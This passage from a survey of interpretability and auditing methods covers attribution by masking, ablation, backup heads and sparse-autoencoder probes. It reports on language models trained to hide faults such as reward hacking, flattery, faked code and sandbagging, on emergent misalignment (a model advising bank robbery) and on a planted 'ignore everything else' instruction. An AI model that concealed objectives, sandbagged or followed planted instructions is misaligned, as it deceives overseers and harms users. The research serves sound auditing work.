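In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masks were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98 runs. A small number of masks can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sentences. This answer depended on two, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

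With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning on three sets of question-answering and summarisation tasks. It also gave planted instructions, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore everything else, the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case because one passage controls the whole answer. A high score means that a sentence influenced the answer, not that it supports the answer, so a sentence that the model misread can also score highly.

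Each new answer requires at least 32 more runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, a successor to ContextCite that does most of its computation only once. AT2 uses attention heads, the units that move information between tokens in a transformer. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and some heads' weights indicate influence much better than others'. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head from 32 random masks on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs in all.

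For a new answer, AT2 scores each passage by multiplying each head's weight on it by the head's learned coefficient and adding up the results. This takes less than half as long as one run of the model, and the scores were about as good as those from a separate regression with many masks. AT2 can also score the sentences of a model's written reasoning by their influence on the final answer. AT2's scores only predict the effect of removing a passage, so an auditor should still delete the top-scoring passages as a check.

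### COAR

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) masks parts of the network itself. Its method, COAR, switches off a random 5% or 10% of the parts by setting their weights to zero, then records the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. For each image, it fits a separate ordinary least squares regression to predict this margin from the masks.

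| Network | Parts | Number of parts | Share switched off | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolution filters | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution filters | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer | Rows of weight matrices | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

There are more masks than parts in every case, so COAR doesn't need the lasso or an assumption that few parts matter. On ResNet-50, its predictions for new random masks had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, compared with 0.34 for leave-one-out. COAR predicts by adding the parts' scores, so this correlation is also evidence that much of the effect of switching off 5% of the filters is additive.

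Shah and colleagues used the scores to change what networks do. Switching off eight filters of ResNet-50 cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. In another test, they trained a ResNet-18 on images in which a blue square marked half of the aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. They compared scores for ten images with and without the square and switched off 25 filters, which raised accuracy back to 84%. An auditor would need to know the trigger already to make this comparison.

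Switching off only 5% of the parts keeps the network working almost normally, but makes interactions between parts hard to study. Both members of a given pair are off in one run out of 400, and ResNet-50 has about 258 million pairs of filters.

Other methods learn which parts to keep instead of drawing masks at random. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) attributes a language model's outputs to its internal representations and weights. Two older methods of this kind need about 50 times as much compute, because they train a separate mask for each number of parts to keep.

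### SPEX and ProxySPEX

A text of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words and about 8 trillion groups of five, so a regression can't include a column for each. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the important groups without listing them all. They write the model's output as

f(S) = Σ_T F(T) (−1)^|S ∩ T|

where S is the set of inputs kept and the sum runs over all groups T of inputs. The sign is positive when S contains an even number of T's members. Every function of the masks has this form, called its Fourier transform. SPEX assumes that only a few of the coefficients F(T) are far from zero.

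SPEX designs its masks instead of drawing them independently. A set of 256 related masks sorts all the coefficients into 256 bins and reveals the total in each. Since few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. To identify its group of inputs, SPEX repeats the runs with some inputs switched between kept and masked. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched inputs, so each repetition gives one yes-or-no clue about the group. SPEX chooses which inputs to switch using an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels. It can then identify groups of up to about five inputs despite some noise.

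In one test, SPEX picked out the three sentences, out of 128, that people had marked as necessary to answer a question. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", it found that "never" and "fails" together make the review positive, whereas methods that score single words credited each word separately.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) achieved similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. It went back to independent random masks and fitted boosted trees to the results. It then calculated the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees and kept the largest, about 200 of which were enough.

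Boosted trees work when interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a group with a large coefficient usually contains smaller groups with large coefficients. The trees can then build up the larger group step by step, as the sequential method of Sutera and colleagues does with chains. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups made by removing one member from an important group were also important. When a model needs both of two sentences, the single sentences and the pair all have coefficients of size ¼. Under the "both or neither" rule, the single sentences have coefficients of zero, so the trees have no smaller groups to start from. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do worse on functions without a hierarchy. SPEX doesn't rely on a hierarchy, but it can fail if many coefficients are large.

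Butler and colleagues also masked attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B while it answered questions on American history. Removing heads chosen by ProxySPEX preserved more of the model's accuracy than removing heads chosen by the lasso. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in later layers.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A picture with half its area blacked out may be unlike anything in a model's training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, but whose output changed to "healthy" when irrelevant regions were masked and the tumour was left visible. Averaging over random masks does not remove this kind of error. If blacking out any patch shifts the output slightly towards "healthy", the regression will treat every patch, relevant or not,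 as evidence of a tumour.

Possible remedies include filling the gaps with realistic content, retraining the model on masked inputs, and designing it to accept missing inputs. Sridhar and colleagues correct only the outputs, by training a linear function to turn the model's outputs on a masked input into its prediction for the complete input. This reduced the shift towards particular classes, often by more than more demanding remedies did, and on the brain scans it also improved importance scores on a standard test. But when a mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, and the training still pushes the correction towards "tumour". Restoring the right overall share of each class therefore doesn't prove that each patch's score is right.

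### The value that replaces a missing part

An auditor can switch off a sentence in the input by deleting it, but switching off a neuron requires replacing its output with another number. Zero is a common choice, although *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that this value is arbitrary for the model. Alternatives include the neuron's average activation and its activation on another input.

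For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on a matching false one. Setting it to 5 removes the difference. Setting it to 0 may instead send the rest of the network an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values v on a common scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the matching statement minus the activation on the original. λ is 1 at the original activation, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 at the matching statement's activation. For the true statement in the example, m = 5 and Δ = −2, so replacing the activation with zero gives λ = −5. Replacing it with the average activation over a balanced data set gives a λ near zero on average, but not for every pair of statements.

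*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) recommends replacing a switched-off part's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. Any extra damage from another replacement comes from misleading the rest of the network, not from the loss of information. An auditor can also repeat the regression with several replacement values and see which parts score highly with all of them.

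### Compensation by the remaining parts

Switching off a part can change what other parts contribute. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how the small language model GPT-2 continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 in log-probability, and three attention heads contribute to this preference. Removing all three changes the difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

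Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model. Their method measures each head's effect before and after removing the three main heads, then ranks heads by how much their effect grows. It scored 0.94 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The auditor has to know the main heads in advance.

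Random masks can reveal backups without this knowledge, because they sometimes switch off all the main heads at once. With three main heads, this happens in one run in eight if half of all heads are off, and in one run in 8,000 if 5% are off. Similarly, two redundant sentences each get a score of 0.5 if each is missing half the time, and 0.05 if each is missing 5% of the time. Masks that remove more therefore expose more compensation, but they also take the model further from normal operation.

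Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation need not involve dormant parts. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, they gradually changed the strength of one or two key neurons. Of the 81 later components they tested that these neurons could influence, 68 changed their contribution to the verdict roughly in proportion. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, whose contribution moved in the opposite direction to the key neurons' signal, so weakening that signal reduces their opposition to it. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the "Mary" task behaved the same way.

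Other evidence suggests this is only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten information-retrieving heads from the model Pythia-410M, one at a time. Opposition from other heads fell almost to zero, as expected under the counterweight account, while the contribution of backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce that growth, so the backups must also respond to indirect changes.

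Parts of a model also often oppose each other when nothing is switched off. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, layers partly reverse what the layer just before them added. An internal part's score therefore measures its net effect after later layers have responded, which can be much smaller than the part's own contribution.

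### Important parts without a clear meaning

An auditor can read a high-scoring sentence, but a neuron or an attention head may have no meaning that anyone can put into words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes switching off heads as the strongest available way to establish causes inside a network, but warns that heads with several functions are hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues used COAR's scores to identify three filters and switched them off, which corrected a network that had mistaken a ballpoint pen for a keyboard. The scores did not show what those filters detect.

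Even when a component has a label, the label can mislead. Ahmad and colleagues chose components because these directly raise or lower the model's scores for words about truth and falsehood. In the intact models, some of these components had no effect on the verdict and others worked against it.

Random masks also don't solve the problem of arbitrary coordinates. When a concept is spread evenly over a layer, every coordinate gets the same tiny score. Masking the features of a sparse autoencoder avoids this and gives the auditor parts that often have descriptions, but the scores then depend on which dictionary the autoencoder learned.

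## Have small sets of interpretable features helped auditors?

Short lists of features have clearly helped auditors when the features were named inputs, such as a defendant's age or number of previous offences. Results are more mixed for language models. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have helped researchers explain a fault they already knew about, but they added little to the search for hidden faults in one large test. Simpler methods are usually better at detecting a known concept.

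### The inputs of a risk score

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, audited four risk scores without being able to query the models behind them. For each score they had only a table with people's recorded details, their scores and what later happened to them. They fitted two models to the same columns. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what happened. Both have the form

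g(y) = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where g is a fixed transformation, each hᵢ is a curve for one variable and each hᵢⱼ is an optional interaction between two. An auditor can plot the curves, and can subtract one model's curve from the other's to see where the score departs from the outcomes.

Two of the scores served as checks because their inputs were known. One was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops and 40 variables, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other variable zero. The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said the score used eight of the 16 variables in the table, and the mimic model gave no importance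 to the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give importance to those eight, so the police had left out variables that would have helped predict shootings.

COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, was harder to audit because its inputs were unknown. The effect of previous offences was similar in the mimic and outcome models, but the effects of race and gender differed. Compared with the recorded outcomes, COMPAS overestimated risk for African Americans and women, and underestimated it for white defendants and men. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

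But none of their mimic models predicted COMPAS well. The typical error was about two points on a ten-point scale. Training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1, and adding 3,000 people to the full data lowered it to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main cause. They then tested for missing variables. If a score uses a variable that is absent from the table but helps to predict the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. This weakens the finding about race, because the curves would show the same gap if COMPAS gave too much weight to a missing variable correlated with race. Tan and colleagues could not rule that out by changing a defendant's recorded race and rerunning COMPAS.

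To check stability across samples, they refitted both models on many random splits of the data and drew 95% confidence intervals around each curve and each difference. These intervals apply to one point on one curve at a time, so unlike the bound for stability selection, they do not limit the total number of false differences an auditor might report.

### A hidden fault in a language model

A language model has no short list of named inputs for auditors to start from. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a fault and to conceal it, then ask the auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early exercise of this kind, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers, and three of the four teams discovered it.

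SAE-based techniques at first looked like the best tool for that task. Marks, the study's first author, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative, and concluded that training data are easier to understand without looking inside the model than researchers had realised. Only auditors who have the training data can do this. The exercise had one hidden objective and four teams, so it could not measure how much any single tool contributed.

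Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and faking solutions to programming problems. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with 40,000 documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models.

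The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table gives success rates over all 56 models. "Helper" means another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool.

| Extra tool | Reads or changes activations? | Success rate |
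|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | No | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with helper | No | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the SAE tool, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features at each token. They discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. On average, tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage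 points.

SAE features did help in one case, where the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws that regulate AI. The agent found it in one of 16 runs without a tool and in eight of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, so the result may overstate how well the SAE tool works. If the tool had no effect, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance in about one in 130 such comparisons, and there were 56 comparisons for each tool.

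In another case, the agent did not use informative features. The model faked solutions to programming problems, and one of the features concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for faked solutions. A more capable agent might have done better, so the low success rate reflects the agent as well as the features. Repeating each audit 16 times shows how much the agent's conclusions vary, but every run used the same public SAE, so we can't tell whether a retrained SAE would have provided the same features.

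Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, planted a different fault in their models, which deliberately did worse on tests than they could. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify these models. The auditing team did not try SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found some suspicious SAE features in two models, relating to programming errors, hedging and refusal. In one of these models, they also found features related to behaviours that served as distractions, and the auditors might have mistaken these features for evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues still disagree about whether SAEs would have helped.

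### A fault that appears after fine-tuning

Features have been more useful for explaining a fault that researchers can already produce at will. A language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features:

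1. Run GPT-4o on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the fault, before and after fine-tuning, and compute how much each feature's average activation changed.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activation rose most.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, by adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token. Keep the ten that produce the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
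4. Read the texts on which those ten features are most active.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely.

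Steering a feature gives much better evidence than correlation that the feature influences the behaviour. But the procedure scores and steers one feature at a time, like marginal screening, so it would miss features that cause misalignment only in combination.

Wang and colleagues tested the result across many fine-tuned models. They ranked the features by their average rise in nine misaligned models, but found that any one misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. They had chosen features that rise in misaligned models, which partly explains this separation.

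Models trained on mixtures of good and bad data are a fairer test. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, but misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning. A developer who stopped training runs because of it would also stop some that would never have produced a misaligned model, and would need to know how many. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

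Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They already knew the fault, had prompts that elicited it and could grade the answers automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so there were few other changes to confuse the comparison. To see what an auditor without the 44 prompts could find, they ranked the features again by how much they changed on the fine-tuning examples. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of the 2.1 million. An auditor could read 100 descriptions, but would need some measure of the fault to run the steering test.

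All these results come from one SAE. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and jailbreak characters (roles that users ask a model to play so that it ignores its rules). It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The same kinds of feature therefore recur across models and dictionaries, which matters more to an auditor than whether one exact direction recurs. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

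### An unwanted cue

Sometimes an auditor has to stop a classifier from using a cue, such as gender, that happened to predict the right answer in the training data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called SHIFT. It estimates how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's output, and a person then inspects the most influential ones and switches off those that should be irrelevant to the task.

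They tested SHIFT on short biographies of professors and nurses, using the small language model Pythia-70M. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the labels didn't show which of the two the classifier should learn. Accuracy on balanced test data shows which one it learned. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* later compared the method with simpler ones. The table combines results from both. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

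| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, with 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 features at the embedding layer switched off | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features switched off | 84% | 58.5% |
| Trained after deleting gendered words, with no SAE | 93.7% | 89.2% |
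| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data. But most of its effect came from features at the embedding layer, where the model represents each token before taking any context into account. Those features can detect little more than individual words such as "she". Deleting gendered words from the biographies worked just as well as SHIFT and needed no SAE. (The classifier in that test read an earlier layer. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting the words gave 86.5%.)

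Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected and is now less confident that SHIFT would work on subtler cues. SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting gendered words, which requires the analyst to suspect gender already. Reading the influential features could reveal a cue that nobody had suspected.

SHIFT also depends on a person to judge which influential features are irrelevant. The accuracies in the table reflect one set of judgements, and another analyst might have switched off different features. Gadgil and colleagues ranked features automatically on a similar task, but this hardly helped.

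A newer study, Shan and Mueller's *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, suggests that the approach can work on a larger model. Switching off selected SAE features in Gemma 2 9B reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions without harming the model's ability to recognise the demographic groups associated with names.

### A known concept

An auditor who knows what to look for usually uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A dense probe uses all the coordinates of a layer, while an SAE probe uses a few SAE features. There was good reason to expect SAE probes to do better when data are scarce or misleading. If a concept corresponds to a few features, a probe limited to a few features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Ng proved that the lasso has this advantage.

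In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested small sets of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them. They compared this method with five standard classifiers that used the model's activations directly.

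They asked whether adding SAE probes to the methods an analyst can choose from would improve the results. For each task, the analyst picks the method that does best on validation data, and the comparison uses that method's score on separate test data. This prevents SAE probes from winning merely because one of many variants happens to do well on the test. With plenty of balanced data, the analyst would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

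SAE probes did no better under harder conditions:

- With training sets of between two and 1,024 examples, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement on average.
- The same was true when one class made up as little as 5% of the examples.
- When up to half of the training labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations.
- On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE probes often generalised worse.

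One feature shows how the last kind of failure can happen. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On French translations of the sentences, its score fell to 0.64. The feature had seemed to represent the concept of a living room, but it responded mainly to the English phrase.

An earlier study by researchers at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues traced such an advantage to a weak baseline. When each probe used only a text's last token, SAE probes beat the baseline 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's highest activation across the text raised this to 19.6%. The earlier study had also taken the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activations, but that value means little because the coordinates are arbitrary. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the probe on raw activations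 a better way to combine tokens, SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

SAE features did help to find mistakes in two datasets. In a set of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, a feature for punctuation separated the two groups surprisingly well, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one feature did not match many of the labels, and a vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary logistic regression also led to both discoveries, but it was considerably less accurate than the single feature on the mislabelled sentences.

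The conclusion about probes does not depend on a single SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs of three sizes, repeated the main tests on a second language model, and compared eight SAE designs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025 on a task closer to an auditor's concerns, detecting harmful user requests, including disguised ones. They trained probes on 4,046 examples from Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 with new disguises and new kinds of harmless request. The dense probe scored an almost perfect 0.999 on the same scale. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the dense probe on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed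 only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded useful information. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.05 lower on the new requests than one trained on the activations themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a more general reason to doubt SAEs. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. It may also be that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not provide a short list.

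Like Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith and colleagues found SAE features useful for checking data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. They corrected this imbalance before training any probes, which probably helped the dense probe too. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

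### Discovery and detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these negative results all concern concepts that the researcher specified in advance. Researchers can train a probe for a concept they already have in mind, such as whether a text mentions dogs. If they want to find out what makes people click on a headline, they have no concept to train a probe for, but they can select the SAE features that predict clicks and read their descriptions. In one study that the paper cites, this approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and human raters found them more helpful.

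A hypothesis found this way can also be tested without the SAE. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines by hand and check. An unreliable feature therefore does less harm than it would in a probe. So does a feature that would not reappear if the SAE were retrained, since the hypothesis can be true either way. Testing does not help with hypotheses that the SAE misses, however, and an auditor looking for a hidden danger would worry most about those.

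SAE features helped little in AuditBench, which tests discovery. One reason may be that the tool had no response variable to guide the choice of features. The headline study chose features that predict clicks, and Wang and colleagues chose features that rose after fine-tuning. The AuditBench agent saw the features that were most active on general prompts and had to guess which were unusual. Comparing each model with the original Llama might have given the agent a more useful list. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. But an outside auditor may not have an earlier version of the model, and ordinary training changes far more than one behaviour.

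Marks also objects that a probe limited to a few SAE features might not generalise better than a dense probe, even if the SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into human concepts. The probing experiments therefore test whether simple rules generalise well, rather than whether SAEs find the right concepts. A fairer test would let a person use the feature descriptions to choose which features the probe may use, as SHIFT does. A researcher on the DeepMind project replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap on that task still counts against SAEs. The team also based its change of priorities on failures at other tasks and on known defects such as feature absorption.

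Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding unexpected problems, and more to cases where no available data can separate a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a model might tell people what it believes or what they already believe. Both mechanisms give the same answers when the person and the model agree, so such examples cannot train a probe to distinguish them. A reader of the exchange doubted that this would often be an obstacle, since a developer willing to invest heavily in interpretability could put the same effort into creating data that do separate the two. *SHIFT relies on token-level features* proposes testing SHIFT on problems of this kind, such as removing flattery from the models that score answers during training, but reports no known attempts to do so.
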